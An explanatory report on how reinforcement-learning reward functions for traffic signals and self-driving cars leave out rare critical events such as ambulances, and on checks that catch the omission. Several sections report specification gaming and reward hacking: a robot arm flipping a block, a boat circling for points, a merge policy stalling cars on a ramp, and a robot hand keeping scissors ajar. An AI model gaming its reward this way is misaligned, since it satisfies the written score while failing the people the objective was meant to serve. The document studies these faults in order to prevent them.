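# Rare but critical events left out of reward functions in reinforcement-learning controllers

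## Learned controllers, reward functions and missing events

Reinforcement learning (RL) trains a controller by trial and error to collect as much reward, a numerical score, as it can over time. Engineers have applied it to traffic signals, self-driving cars, robots and ride-hailing dispatch. The controller learns to do whatever its reward function scores highly. Designers tend to write that function with everyday operation in mind, so it may leave out rare critical events, which make up a tiny share of operating time but carry a large share of the possible harm.

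An ambulance may reach a four-way junction where a learned controller sets the lights. *iLLM-TSC* (Pang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes such a junction. It has eight traffic movements, one straight on and one turning from each arm. These are grouped into four phases, each made up of movements that do not conflict and can get a green light together. The controller picks the next phase every five seconds.

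In RL, the *state* is the full condition of the junction at one moment, including every vehicle's position, speed and type. The *observation* is the part of the state that reaches the controller. In Pang and colleagues' design, it consists of five numbers for each movement, forty in total: average speed, the share of the road that vehicles occupy, the length of the jam in metres, its length in vehicles, and whether the movement has a green light. None of these shows what kind of vehicle is waiting. (Pang and colleagues call the forty numbers the state, as many papers do. *The Real Deal*, a review of RL for traffic signals by Chen, Fang and Sadeh (2022), explains the difference.) An *action* is the choice of the next phase. The *reward* is the score that follows each action, here the negative of the average waiting time, so that shorter waits score higher. The *policy* is the learned rule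 that maps observations to actions. The *return* is the sum of rewards over a run, usually with later rewards discounted.

Training searches for the policy with the highest expected return:

$$\pi^* = \arg\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t r_t\right]$$

Here $\pi$ is a policy, $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over everything random, such as when cars arrive. The discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. If $\gamma$ is 0.99 and the controller acts every five seconds, a reward one minute away counts for about 89 percent as much as an immediate one. The sum over future steps matters because a choice that looks good now can do damage later. Chen and colleagues point out that clearing one junction may jam the next.

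Suppose the ambulance stands behind three cars on the northern arm while twenty cars queue on the east-west road. Five more seconds of red would add 20 vehicle-seconds of waiting on the northern arm, or 100 on the east-west road. Other things being equal, a policy that minimises average waiting keeps the east-west road moving, as it would if the ambulance were a van.

### What the designers coded and what they wanted

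The controller has made no mistake by its own score. The problem is the gap between the *written reward*, the reward function the designers coded, and the *intended objective*, what the designers and the people affected want from the controller, whether or not anyone has written it down. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) shows how much an intended objective can include. For a self-driving car, it lists progress, travel time, collisions, traffic law, fuel, wear on the vehicle, the passengers' experience and several effects on people outside the car. To write the reward, someone has to identify every item, express it as a quantity and combine the quantities into a single number.

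Traffic-signal research has mostly used narrow reward functions. Chen and colleagues cite an earlier survey of 160 papers in which queue length was the most common basis for the reward, at 30 percent. Only three of the 160 papers accounted for any vehicles other than private ones.

A narrow reward of this kind can look sound for a long time. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, argue that designers usually picture a range of behaviour and choose a reward that fits the objective across that range. They define a written reward as a reasonable proxy for the true one if the two are positively correlated over the states and actions that an existing "base" policy visits. Under this definition, the two rewards can still differ by any amount in states that the base policy seldom or never reaches. A reward based on average waiting time can therefore track the true reward through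 months of normal traffic and still be badly wrong for the minute in which an ambulance arrives.

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) warns that an objective covering only one aspect of a large environment "may implicitly express indifference over other aspects of the environment". Its example is a robot that earns reward only for moving a box across a room. If a vase of water stands in the way, the robot will probably knock it over, because even a tiny gain on the task outweighs damage that carries no penalty. A designer who thinks of the vase can add a penalty for breaking it, but a room contains many other things the robot could damage, and it may not be feasible to list them all.

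A controller whose reward function omits ambulances treats them like any other vehicle, so it may still serve one promptly by chance. If the ambulance is in the longest queue, the controller gives it a green light at once, and an engineer who watched only that run would conclude that the controller handles ambulances well. *SignalClaw* (Lei, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) reports this kind of luck in simulation, where a simple rule that serves the direction under most pressure from queues sometimes favoured the emergency vehicle's phase, though nothing in the rule refers to emergency vehicles.

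### Five gaps that look alike from the kerb

A missing term in the reward function is one of five gaps that can leave an ambulance stuck at a red light, and each gap needs a different fix.

| Gap | At the junction | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| No reward term | The reward counts an ambulance's wait exactly like a van's. | Write a term for the event. |
| No observation | The reward penalises a held ambulance, but the detectors report only queues and speeds. | Add a detector or radio message that marks the event, and feed it to the policy. |
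| No training example | Reward and detectors both register ambulances, but none ever drove through the training simulation. | Put the event into the training traffic. |
| Too few examples | Everything is in place, but an ambulance turns up once in many thousands of training decisions and the policy barely changes. | Make the event far more frequent in training than on the street. |
| Wrong weight | The penalty for holding the ambulance is smaller than the gain from clearing twenty cars. | Reset the weight, and check it against choices on which people agree. |

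*Omission* means that the written reward has no term that registers the event. *Event-blind* is broader and describes any controller whose reward, observations or training data contain nothing that marks the event.

The distinction matters in practice because fixing one gap can be worthless while another remains. Suppose a designer adds a heavy penalty for delayed ambulances but doesn't change the forty numbers the policy observes. If a queue with an ambulance in it and a queue with a van in it produce the same forty numbers, the policy must respond to both in the same way, however heavy the penalty. During training the penalty then acts as noise, and at best it shifts the general timing, perhaps towards shorter reds for everyone. Adding an ambulance detector without an ambulance term in the reward does no better, because the new input has almost no bearing on the policy's score.

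When a controller has several gaps at once, it is hard to tell which one caused a failure. Lei and colleagues trained a deep Q-network, a common type of RL controller, on three scenarios of ordinary traffic and then ran it unchanged on scenarios with emergency vehicles. Those vehicles waited several times as long as they did under a system built to detect them. Lei and colleagues attribute the failure partly to the training traffic, which contained no emergency vehicles, partly to the observations, which covered only vehicle counts, queues and density, and partly to the use of one policy for every kind of event. They add that even real mixed traffic would contain too few emergency vehicles to give more than a negligible signal. These explanations are plausible, but the researchers did not fix the gaps one at a time, so the experiment cannot show how much each contributed.

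Amodei and colleagues distinguish a shortage of data from a wrong objective. The distinction is useful because a controller with exactly the right reward can still make bad decisions if its training data is poor, and revising the reward code will not fix them.

In *Traffic-R1*, Zou, Yang and colleagues (2025) built a signal controller on a language model with three billion parameters. They trained it first to match experts' choices of phase and then to cut queues and waiting times, without using the part of the prompt reserved for incident reports. In simulation, it still got emergency vehicles through faster than the conventional RL controller in the comparison. Its knowledge from general text apparently made up for the lack of a reward term and training examples for such events. However, the model cannot observe an incident itself, so a person or another system must first describe it in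 text.

A wrong weight is the easiest gap to overlook, because someone reading the code sees the term and moves on. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022) uses the term "misweighting" for a written reward that covers the same concerns as the true one but ranks their importance differently. Knox and colleagues used published reward functions for self-driving cars to compare a trip in which the car crashes halfway to its destination with one in which it never leaves its parking space. Of the nine reward functions that allowed the calculation, seven gave the crash the higher score, because they rewarded progress along the road more than they penalized the collision.

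### Omission and reward hacking

In reward hacking, also known as specification gaming, the agent exploits a term that is in the reward function. Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020), in *Specification gaming*, define it as behaviour that satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome. In one of their examples, a robot arm had to stack a red Lego block on a blue one. Its reward depended on the height of the red block's bottom face, and the arm flipped the red block over instead of stacking it. In another, a boat in a racing game earned reward for hitting green blocks along the track, so it circled, hitting the same blocks, and never finished the race. Knox and colleagues fairly object that the usual names blame the agent for correctly optimising a flawed function.

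Pan and colleagues demonstrated a version of this problem in a traffic simulation, where an RL policy controlled some of the cars merging onto a busy highway. The policy was meant to keep the average commute short, but it was rewarded for high average speed. Small neural networks learned to merge, which slowed the other traffic slightly, while larger ones stopped their cars on the ramp. The highway cars, which were far more numerous, then didn't have to brake, so average speed rose. But the people stuck on the ramp had such long commutes that the policy did worse on the intended objective.

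Unlike the circling boat and the stopped car, a controller that holds an ambulance at a red light earns nothing extra for doing so, and it behaves as it would have without the ambulance. Anyone watching ordinary runs can see that something is wrong with the boat or the car, but an omission isn't visible until the event occurs, which may be long after the tests are over. Knox and colleagues check for the two faults separately. They advise fixing a loophole by removing whatever in the reward encourages it, and fixing a missing attribute by adding it to the reward.

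They also suggest confirming a loophole by comparing the return for a run that contains the bad behaviour with the return for the same run after the smallest change that removes it. If the bad run scores higher, a loophole probably exists. This test needs some care at the junction, where the run that holds the ambulance may well score higher, but only because twenty cars outnumber four vehicles. It would score just as high with a van in the ambulance's place, so swapping the ambulance for a van is a more informative comparison.

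Leaving something out of a reward function can count as reward hacking under the definition in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022). The paper calls a pair of reward functions hackable if there are two policies that they rank in opposite orders. In its example, a robot cleans a house with three rooms, each worth 1 to the owner. A reward for cleaning the attic and the bedroom is harmless, even though it omits the kitchen, because it never gives a higher score to a plan that the owner values less. A reward for cleaning the attic alone is not harmless, because it scores a clean attic at 1 and a clean bedroom and kitchen at 0, while the owner values the first outcome at 1 and the second at 2.

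Their rule of thumb is that a designer may leave out details if together they matter less than any one detail that stays in. Omitting a rare critical event fails this test almost by definition, because a patient in an ambulance matters more than a few seconds of ordinary waiting. Pan and colleagues also tested an omission, using a simulated pandemic policy whose reward covered health and the economy but left out political cost. Larger models imposed restrictions earlier, before the public could see much sign of infection, and did worse on the true reward.

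### Where the evidence comes from

RL controllers are in real-world use. In 2022, Chen and colleagues cited ride-hailing dispatch as a working application but knew of no RL traffic-signal controller that had ever gone into service. Zou and colleagues' model now runs the signals at ten junctions in a Chinese city, on roads that serve more than 55,000 drivers a day, with human experts approving its routine plans. They still describe field deployment as rare. *Evaluating the Robustness of Reinforcement Learning based Adaptive Traffic Signal Control* (2026) lists several remaining obstacles to real-world use, including the practice of training and testing a controller on the same narrow range of traffic.

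Most measured omissions, however, come from simulation. Lei and colleagues ran all their tests on a single grid of sixteen junctions in SUMO, an open-source traffic simulator, and gave their own system error-free reports of every event. Pan and colleagues tested their highway merge on an extension of the same simulator. These experiments show that a policy without the reward term, the observation or the training examples has no way to favour the ambulance, but they are poor evidence of how long ambulances wait on real streets. Many real signals have preemption, a rule that interrupts normal timing to give an emergency vehicle a green light regardless of the policy's output.

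## How rare events get left out, and checks that find them before training

Most omissions result from the usual way of designing a reward function. A designer picks a few quantities that the sensors or simulator can supply, combines them in a weighted sum, trains a controller, watches it run and adjusts the weights until its behaviour looks right. Ambulances can be left out at the first step because the detectors register them as ordinary vehicles. If the simulator has no ambulances either, none of the later steps will prompt the designer to add them.

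### Rewards built from what is easy to measure

Al Rafi, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026), in *Sim2Signal*, write the reward for a traffic signal in its usual form, as a weighted sum of costs:

$$r = -\sum_i w_i\,\phi_i$$

Each $\phi_i$ is a measured cost, such as waiting time scaled to a common range, and each $w_i$ is the weight the designer gives it. An event with no $\phi_i$ of its own effectively has a weight of zero.

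*Adaptive traffic signal control optimization using a novel road partition* (2026) gives a typical example. Its reward combines waiting time, average speed and fuel consumption, all of which the SUMO simulator reports directly. The designers divide the waiting time by 200 seconds, which they treat as a typical maximum, and cap the result at 1. The cap keeps the three terms on a similar scale in ordinary traffic. But waiting beyond 200 seconds doesn't lower the reward any further, so the reward leaves out how severe the worst delays are.

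*Human-Centric Traffic Signal Control for Equity* (Zhang, Nassir and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 44 recent papers on deep RL for groups of junctions and tabulated the terms in their rewards. About a dozen papers used queue length alone, and five more combined it with waiting time. Two counted pedestrians and one had a term for collision risk. None listed a term for emergency vehicles. Longer formulas covered little more. One of the two longest had six terms (delay, queue length, waiting time, throughput, travel time and speed), all of which measure how well traffic flows.

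Zhang and colleagues propose counting delayed people, including pedestrians and bus passengers, instead of delayed vehicles. This corrects a bias towards private cars. But because everyone counts equally, delaying an ambulance with three people on board would count less than delaying a car with four.

A reward term for emergencies is not especially hard to write. *SIGMA* (2026) describes a signal controller whose reward is a weighted sum of five components, one of which measures how well the chosen movements match a list of emergency priorities. The effect of that component depends on its weight, but the example suggests that researchers left such a term out of the other papers' rewards more from habit than because of any technical obstacle.

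Simulators reinforce the habit of leaving rare events out of the reward. More than half of the 44 papers used SUMO, where cars following the standard driver model normally don't collide, so a collision penalty would almost never apply. Al Rafi and colleagues note that transport agencies weigh delay against emissions, safety and fairness, while simulators expose only some of these. They trained controllers on the usual rewards, then tested them in a second simulation that stood in for the street. There they scored the controllers on a hidden objective with different weights and extra terms, such as near-collisions, that the training simulation could not compute.

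They found no existing method for this mismatch, so they built three. One estimates the hidden weights from the total scores of trial runs and then retrains the controller. The three methods recovered less of the lost performance than other methods did when the mismatch was in how the signals carried out commands. Rare events would probably be even harder to correct for, because a run's total score reflects ambulances only if one appeared during the run.

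### Omissions made on purpose

Some designers leave a safety term out of the reward because other equipment already provides that protection. Cabrejas Egea, Howell and colleagues (2020), in *Assessment of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning Traffic Signal Control*, compared reward functions on a simulated junction in Greater Manchester, calibrated with three and a half months of sensor data. They did not test rewards for avoiding accidents, reasoning that signal controllers already address that concern. These controllers are the conventional equipment that carries out the policy's requests, and they enforce minimum green times and safe gaps between conflicting greens whatever the policy requests. The researchers also left out pedestrians, partly so that others could compare the results with earlier work.

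A reward function can safely omit a penalty for conflicting greens, because the hardware prevents them and the penalty would never change the policy. The same reasoning covers ambulances only at junctions with working preemption. The missing term doesn't show whether the designer relied on preemption or never thought of ambulances, and another city may reuse the reward at junctions without preemption.

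Cabrejas Egea and colleagues judged every reward by the average waiting time it produced. A reward for average speed, adjusted for demand, came out best, with waits of 6.1, 8.2 and 14.3 seconds in light, medium and heavy traffic. This yardstick was as blind to ambulances as the rewards were, so the comparison could not have exposed the omission. The consequences may not be confined to simulation, because they report that the research has since gone into use on real traffic. (Chen and colleagues' review, two years later, knew of no such deployment.)

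### Tuning until the behaviour looks right

Booth, Knox and colleagues surveyed 24 RL experts for *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (2023) and found that 92 percent had designed their latest reward function by trial and error. Knox and colleagues had earlier asked researchers on self-driving cars how they designed their reward functions. All eight teams that described their process had written a weighted sum, then changed its weights or terms until they were satisfied with how the trained car drove.

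Trial and error removes some faults. Knox and colleagues saw no blatantly catastrophic loopholes in the driving rewards they reviewed, and they suspect that designers had noticed such behaviour during training and adjusted the rewards to prevent it. But if a reward function omits ambulances and the simulator has none, designers won't discover the omission this way, because the car never mishandles an ambulance during training.

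Booth and colleagues studied the effects of tuning with a toy problem called Hungry Thirsty. An agent moves around a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. It has 200 steps and should spend as many of them as possible not hungry. It cannot eat while thirsty, and at each step it becomes thirsty with a probability of 0.1. A reward function for this problem is four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not. The researchers drew the numbers from nine values, threw out the combinations that were obviously wrong and kept 5,196 reward functions.

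They trained ten agents on each function, measured how long the agents stayed fed during training and ranked the functions by the result. Then they changed one training setting and ranked the functions again. They compared the rankings using Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for reversed ones. Lowering the discount factor from 0.99 to 0.8 gave a tau of 0.07, and changing the learning rate gave 0.11. A smaller test of 107 reward functions under four learning algorithms gave values between −0.08 and 0.25. A reward function that looks good after weeks of tuning may therefore suit only the algorithm and settings the designer used.

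The second part of the study gave 30 practitioners, most of them doctoral students, the same problem and an hour each to choose a reward function, an algorithm and its settings. Of the 22 people to whom the test for overfitting applied, 15 (68 percent) had tried and abandoned a reward function that, with at least one standard algorithm, did much better than the one they submitted.

The result most relevant to rare events is that more reward functions failed in some grid layouts than in others. Each function was supposed to work wherever the food and water were. Of the 30 submitted, 25 were correct when the food and water were in adjacent corners, but only 14 were correct when they were in opposite corners, so 53 percent of the practitioners had failed to encode the task. One practitioner thought being hungry but not thirsty was fairly good and gave it a reward of 0.3, which made standing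 at the water and drinking forever the best policy. Like this practitioner, most participants (83 percent) scored each situation by how good it seemed and overlooked how the rewards would add up.

This study covers one toy problem with a known goal, and nobody in it left out an event. Even so, trained people wrote four numbers that worked in the easy layouts but failed in the hard ones. A designer could overlook far more situations on a city street.

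Language models now write reward functions too, and most of these systems also work by trial and error, according to *Causal Reward World Models* (Yang, Tong and colleagues, 2026). The model proposes terms, the system trains a policy on them, and the results guide the next proposal. In one example, a model rewarded a robot hand for opening a pair of scissors, and the hand collected reward by keeping them slightly open. Yang and colleagues' method instead learns from earlier training runs which terms affect success, so the model can write a usable reward in one pass. Either way, someone has to supply the measure of success. If that measure ignores ambulances, nothing in either method favors adding a term for them.

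### Eight checks on a written reward

A designer can find some of these faults before training. Knox and colleagues developed eight sanity checks and applied them to 19 papers on RL for driving published between 2017 and 2020, examining ten of the papers in detail. The table restates the checks, with examples for a traffic signal.

| Check | What is wrong | Possible example at a junction |
|---|---|---|
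| Unsafe reward shaping | The reward encourages a way of behaving instead of measuring results. | A bonus for changing phase often |
| Preference orderings | People agree that one run is better, and the reward scores the other higher. | Holding an ambulance scores higher than releasing it. |
| Indifference points | The reward accepts more risk, or less, than people would. | A doubtful siren detection never justifies a green light. |
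| Learnable loopholes | A trained policy repeats bad behaviour that the reward encourages. | A side road stays red because the main road always supplies more cars to count. |
| Missing attributes | Something that matters has no term. | No term depends on the type of vehicle. |
| Redundant attributes | Two terms measure the same outcome. | Queue length and waiting time both penalise the same stationary cars. |
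| Trial-and-error design | The designer changed the reward to improve a particular agent's results. | Weights chosen because the trained policy's queues looked short |
| Incomplete description | The published account lacks the reward, discount factor, time step or stopping rule. | Nobody outside the team can calculate a return. |

A reward that fails any of the first four checks has a problem. Knox and colleagues treat the other four as warnings that call for a closer look. The last check, on how fully a paper describes its problem, matters because the other checks depend on that description. Only one of the ten papers they studied in detail gave enough information for an outsider to run them, so they had to write to the researchers behind the other nine.

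Reward shaping can make an omission worse. Designers add shaping terms as hints to speed up learning, and Knox and colleagues found them in 13 of the 19 papers. The hints included staying near the middle of the lane, steering straight and not changing lanes. These are good habits in ordinary traffic, but they can be wrong in an emergency. Knox and colleagues point out that a penalty for changing lanes discourages a car from moving away from a pedestrian who is acting unpredictably. The same penalty would also discourage pulling over for an ambulance, which the car already has no incentive to do if the reward function leaves ambulances out.

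### Comparing two drives

For the preference check, a designer picks two runs that people would rank without hesitation, calculates the return of each, and checks whether the returns give the same ranking. This takes no training and often no simulator. Knox's *How to Specify Aligned Reinforcement Learning Problems* gives a small example in which a car earns 1 point for each stretch of road and loses 1 point for crashing. A car that covers four stretches and then crashes scores 3, while a car that never leaves its parking space scores 0.

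Real reward functions failed in the same way. As the previous section noted, seven of the nine that allowed the calculation scored a drive ending in a crash above staying parked. One published formula that Knox reproduces gives the car between 0 and 1 point for speed at each step, with the full point at 80 kilometres per hour, and deducts 10 points for a collision, so ten steps at that speed offset the collision penalty.

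### Working out how much risk a reward accepts

A reward that ranks the crash below the parked car may still tolerate far too many crashes. To find out how many, Knox and colleagues use a standard idea from utility theory. Take a bad outcome $A$, a safe default $B$ and a good outcome $C$, with returns $G(A) < G(B) < G(C)$. There is some probability $p$ at which gambling on $C$, with $A$ as the penalty for losing, has the same expected return as taking $B$ for certain:

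$$G(B) = p\,G(C) + (1-p)\,G(A)$$

Suppose a driving reward gives a return of 100 for a completed trip, 0 for staying parked and −400 for a crash halfway. The equation becomes

$$0 = 100p - 400(1-p), \quad\text{so}\quad p = 0.8.$$

At this point the car completes four trips for every trip that ends in a crash. If trips are 10 kilometres long, it drives 40 kilometres on the successful ones and 5 on the one that fails:

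$$\left(\frac{p}{1-p} + 0.5\right)\times 10\ \text{km} = 45\ \text{km per collision}$$

Under this reward, a car that crashes every 50 kilometres scores better on average than one that stays parked. A penalty of 400 and a reward of 100 can look reasonable until someone calculates that average. For driving to score better than staying parked only when the car averages more than 500,000 kilometres per collision, the penalty would have to be about 5 million, or 50,000 times the reward for a completed trip.

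Knox and colleagues calculated the same figure for nine published reward functions and compared it with estimates for human drivers. None of the nine required safer driving than their estimate for a legally drunk American aged 16 or 17. Under the most cautious one, a policy that crashed 2,000 times as often as that driver would have been acceptable. One of the nine came from a racing game, where real-world standards do not apply, and all came from research prototypes that are now at least six years old. They are evidence of how people design rewards, but weak evidence about the cars on the road today.

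The designers had a practical reason for small penalties. A car crashes constantly early in training, and if each crash brings a huge penalty, the algorithm may learn not to drive at all, which is the right choice under those rewards, and then never improve. Knox and colleagues say designers can instead begin with a reasonably good policy, or start with a small penalty and raise it in stages to its true value as the driving improves. They argue that the true reward should reflect what people want and should not change with the skill of the current policy. Designers who use a very large penalty also need to check the training code for clipping, which Knox lists among the traps. Some algorithms limit every reward to a fixed range, and if that range is −1 to 1, a collision penalty of a million shrinks to the size of the reward for arriving.

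Abouelazm, Michel and Zöllner (2024), in *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning in the Context of Autonomous Driving*, found that most papers still added reward terms together, either unweighted or with hand-set weights. The simplest safety term, a fixed penalty for any collision, penalizes a low-speed bump as much as hitting a pedestrian at high speed.

### The same checks with an ambulance

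The preference check transfers easily to the junction from the previous section, where an ambulance stands behind three cars on the northern arm and twenty cars queue on the east-west road. In the first run, the controller holds the northern arm for another 30 seconds. In the second, it gives the northern arm a green light at once and holds the east-west road for 15 seconds. Ignoring new arrivals and the time cars take to move off, the extra waiting is:

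- **Hold the ambulance:** 4 vehicles × 30 seconds = 120 vehicle-seconds
- **Release the ambulance:** 20 vehicles × 15 seconds = 300 vehicle-seconds

A reward based on waiting time is higher for the first run, but almost everyone would choose the second. Swapping the ambulance for a van, as in the previous section, leaves both totals unchanged, so the reward has no term for the ambulance. If it had one with too little weight, the swap would change the totals without changing which run scores higher.

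The same sum shows how large a new term must be. Suppose each second the ambulance waits counts as $w$ ordinary vehicle-seconds. The penalty for holding it is then $90 + 30w$, and the penalty for releasing it is still 300, so the reward ranks the runs correctly only if $w$ is above 7. With forty cars on the east-west road, the penalty for releasing the ambulance is 600, and $w$ must be above 17. A designer who checked a weight of 10 against only the first case would approve a reward that fails in heavier traffic, when an ambulance most needs the help.

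An indifference calculation is useful when the detector makes mistakes. Suppose $w$ is 20 and the detector reports an ambulance that may turn out to be a van. The penalty for releasing the northern arm is 300 either way. The penalty for holding it is 690 if the ambulance is real and 120 if it isn't. The expected penalties are equal when the probability of a real ambulance is 180/570, or about 32 percent. Traffic engineers and ambulance crews can say whether that threshold seems right, though they would struggle to judge a weight of 20.

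Knox and colleagues suggest that designers might avoid arbitrary weights by expressing every term in money. Governments already price small reductions in the risk of death. For example, the US Department of Transportation valued a statistical life at $11.6 million in 2020. Using that figure here would also require estimating how much each minute of delay raises a patient's risk of dying.

### Scoring a reward against human rankings

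The checks so far give a yes or no for each pair of runs. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, combine many such pairs into one score, the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient. A person ranks a set of runs, the designer ranks the same runs by their returns, and a version of Kendall's tau measures the agreement:

$$\sigma_{\text{TAC}} = \frac{P - Q}{\sqrt{(P+Q+X_0)(P+Q+Y_0)}}$$

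$P$ is the number of pairs that the person and the reward rank the same way, and $Q$ is the number they rank in opposite ways. $X_0$ counts pairs that tie only under the reward, and $Y_0$ counts pairs that tie only in the person's ranking. The score runs from −1 to 1.

Their example uses returns of 10 for a safe trip, 0 for staying parked and −50 for a crash. It adds a gamble with a 90 percent chance of the safe trip and a 10 percent chance of the crash, which has an expected return of 4. The gamble therefore ranks above staying parked, though most people would rather stay parked. The four options make six pairs, and the reward ordering matches people's preferences on five and contradicts them on one, so the score is (5 − 1)/6, or about 0.67.

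In a study with 11 RL practitioners, each participant repeatedly chose between two ready-made reward functions for Hungry Thirsty. They picked the one that trained better agents 65 percent of the time when they saw only the functions, and 93 percent of the time when they also saw the coefficient. In *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026) then gave 11 practitioners a harder task, tuning the eight weights of a reward for landing a simulated spacecraft. Agents trained on the resulting rewards reached the landing pad in 63 percent of runs for the six people who saw the coefficient and 20 percent for the five who did not. The groups are very small, but practitioners did better with the coefficient in both studies.

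The coefficient counts every pair equally, which is a weakness when critical events are rare. Suppose a designer ranks 12 runs of ordinary traffic, which make 66 pairs, and the reward agrees with the ranking on all of them. The score is 1. If the designer then adds a pair in which one run holds an ambulance and the other releases it, and the reward gets that pair wrong, the score falls only to 65/67, or 0.97, which most people would accept. If the designer never adds the pair, the score stays at 1. Muslimani and colleagues warn that runs from a limited region of states and actions may not reveal faults elsewhere, and they recommend ranking runs with clearly different behaviour. A designer who cares about ambulances should report the ambulance pairs separately.

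The coefficient also cannot supply a missing term. In the spacecraft study, Muslimani and colleagues assume that the eight features they provide are enough to express the goal. But if tuning finds no combination of weights that ranks a pair correctly when the right order is obvious, the reward probably lacks a term.

They also developed a way to learn the weights directly from human comparisons. In the racing game Gran Turismo 7, they used comparisons that favoured aggressive driving. The default reward, used as a baseline, gives collisions a weight of 0.5, but the learned weight was near zero, which effectively removed the penalty for contact. That suited the style they had asked for, but in other settings, comparisons collected with one concern in mind could effectively remove a safety term without anyone deleting it.

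Automated reward audits also exist, but mainly for language models. *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (2026) trains one model to exploit weaknesses in a learned reward and another to recognise the exploits. Such an audit would find little at the junction, because a controller that keeps an ambulance waiting is not exploiting anything. For driving, Abouelazm and colleagues found no comprehensive framework for validating rewards apart from the eight checks, which they consider impractical to do by hand in such a complex domain.

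### Where the list of events comes from

Every method above works only on events that somebody has thought of. In the check for missing attributes, which is meant to help, the designer compares the reward with a list of everything that matters. The check is worth doing, since Abouelazm and colleagues found nine papers whose rewards left out comfort entirely, although passengers feel it on every trip. Knox reproduces four published driving rewards, with terms for things such as progress, speed, collisions, lane changes and red lights. None has a term for an emergency vehicle or a police officer directing traffic.

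However, a designer can address an attribute in the reward function and still miss rare events that involve it. For example, a designer could take traffic law and effects on people outside the car from the list by Knox and colleagues, penalize speeding and hitting pedestrians, and never think of an ambulance. Finding such events takes a different kind of work, which safety engineers call hazard analysis.

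One widely used method is System-Theoretic Process Analysis, or STPA, which Nancy Leveson and colleagues developed at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The analysts first agree on the losses they want to prevent, such as a death because an ambulance arrived late, and on the hazardous conditions that could lead to them. Next they draw the control structure, showing who or what gives commands and what information comes back. At the junction it would include the policy, the signal hardware, the detectors, the drivers, the police and the ambulance control room. Then they go through each command and consider four ways in which it could cause harm. For a green light on the northern arm, the results might look like this:

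| How the command could cause harm | Event at the junction |
|---|---|
| It doesn't come when needed. | An ambulance waits on the northern arm while the east-west road keeps its green light. |
| It comes when it shouldn't. | Police have closed the road ahead, and the green light sends cars towards the closure. |
| It comes too early or too late. | The light changes only after the ambulance has waited through a full queue on the other road. |
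| It stops too soon or lasts too long. | The green light ends after the three cars have crossed, and the ambulance has to stop again. |

Finally, the analysts look for causes. The detectors may not recognise an ambulance, for example, or the message about the closure may never reach the controller. This step helps them tell a missing reward term from a missing observation. Three of the events in the table concern ambulances, but they need different comparisons. A reward that penalises only the wait before the first green light would pass the first of these comparisons but could fail the last.

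ISO 21448, a standard for road vehicles, addresses the "safety of the intended functionality" (SOTIF). It covers hazards that arise although nothing has broken, for instance because the specification did not cover a situation. Its companion, ISO 26262, covers hazards from faults in electrical and electronic systems. A car whose reward function leaves out a rare event fits within ISO 21448, since its sensors, computer and brakes may all work as designed. The standard directs engineers to look for the conditions that trigger such hazards and to reduce both known and undiscovered hazardous scenarios. It does not apply to traffic signals, but the same reasoning can be used for them.

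Abouelazm and colleagues point out that neither standard defines safety in a form suitable for a reward function. Hazard analysis instead supplies the events to check. For each event, the designer writes a pair of runs, calculates their returns and sees whether the reward ranks them correctly. If the designer decides to leave an event to other equipment, as in Manchester, the list of events is the place to record which equipment and on what assumptions.

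The list will still be incomplete, because analysts can include only events they can imagine or find in accident records. It also cannot show whether training will produce a policy that acts on a correct reward. The trained controller has to be tested for both problems.

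## What a trained controller does where its reward is silent

A traffic signal controller picks a phase every five seconds, whether or not its reward function covers what is happening at the junction. If the reward has no term for an event, the other terms determine what the controller does, and its behaviour is rarely random. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) points out that an agent outside its training conditions may stop acting usefully, or may keep its skills but use them towards the wrong goal, for example by avoiding every obstacle on the way to the wrong place. That paper is about agents that pursue something other than their training reward, whereas an omission is a fault in the reward itself. The skills survive in the same way, though, and a controller that keeps an ambulance waiting may clear the other queues as well as ever.

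What happens to the ambulance depends on how the controller's options score under the written reward. One option may score higher on the routine objective, for reasons that would be sound if there were no ambulance. The options may score the same, so that something arbitrary determines the choice. Or a term in the reward may directly reinforce the harmful action.

### Twelve cars and one ambulance

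Suppose twelve cars are waiting on the north-south road and an ambulance is waiting alone on the east-west road. The reward is the negative of waiting time, and giving a road the green light ends the wait of every vehicle on it. The last column shows what would change if the reward counted the ambulance as $w$ cars.

| Next five seconds | Waiting saved (vehicle-seconds) | With the ambulance counted as $w$ cars |
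|---|---|---|
| Green for north-south | 12 × 5 = 60 | 60 |
| Green for east-west | 1 × 5 = 5 | 5$w$ |

The policy holds the ambulance because 60 is more than 5. It would release the ambulance only if $5w$ exceeded 60, meaning that the ambulance counted for more than twelve cars. Even a designer who thought of ambulances and gave them a weight of ten would see no change in this case.

The threshold of twelve applies to a single decision in which all the waiting ends at once. Real queues drain gradually, and RL adds up rewards over many steps. Suppose instead that each five-second green lets through either two cars or the ambulance. Clearing the twelve cars first takes six greens and delays the ambulance by 30 seconds. Sending the ambulance first delays each car by five seconds, which adds 60 vehicle-seconds of waiting. Ignoring discounting and the time lost in changing phase, the policy still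 makes the ambulance wait if it counts as one car, but would send it first if it counted as more than two.

The ambulance's wait also grows with the traffic. If one more car joins the north-south queue every five seconds, the queue takes a minute to clear. If two join, it never shrinks, and the ambulance waits as long as the rush lasts unless something outside the policy limits how long the light stays red. A fixed-time plan, though much cruder, could do better. The one Pang and colleagues used for comparison gives each phase 25 seconds, so with four phases every road gets a green light within about a minute and a half.

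In a simulation by Pang and colleagues, an emergency vehicle approaches a junction, and the trained policy picks the signal phase that serves the fuller lanes. A language model that reviews each of the policy's decisions then overrules this one.

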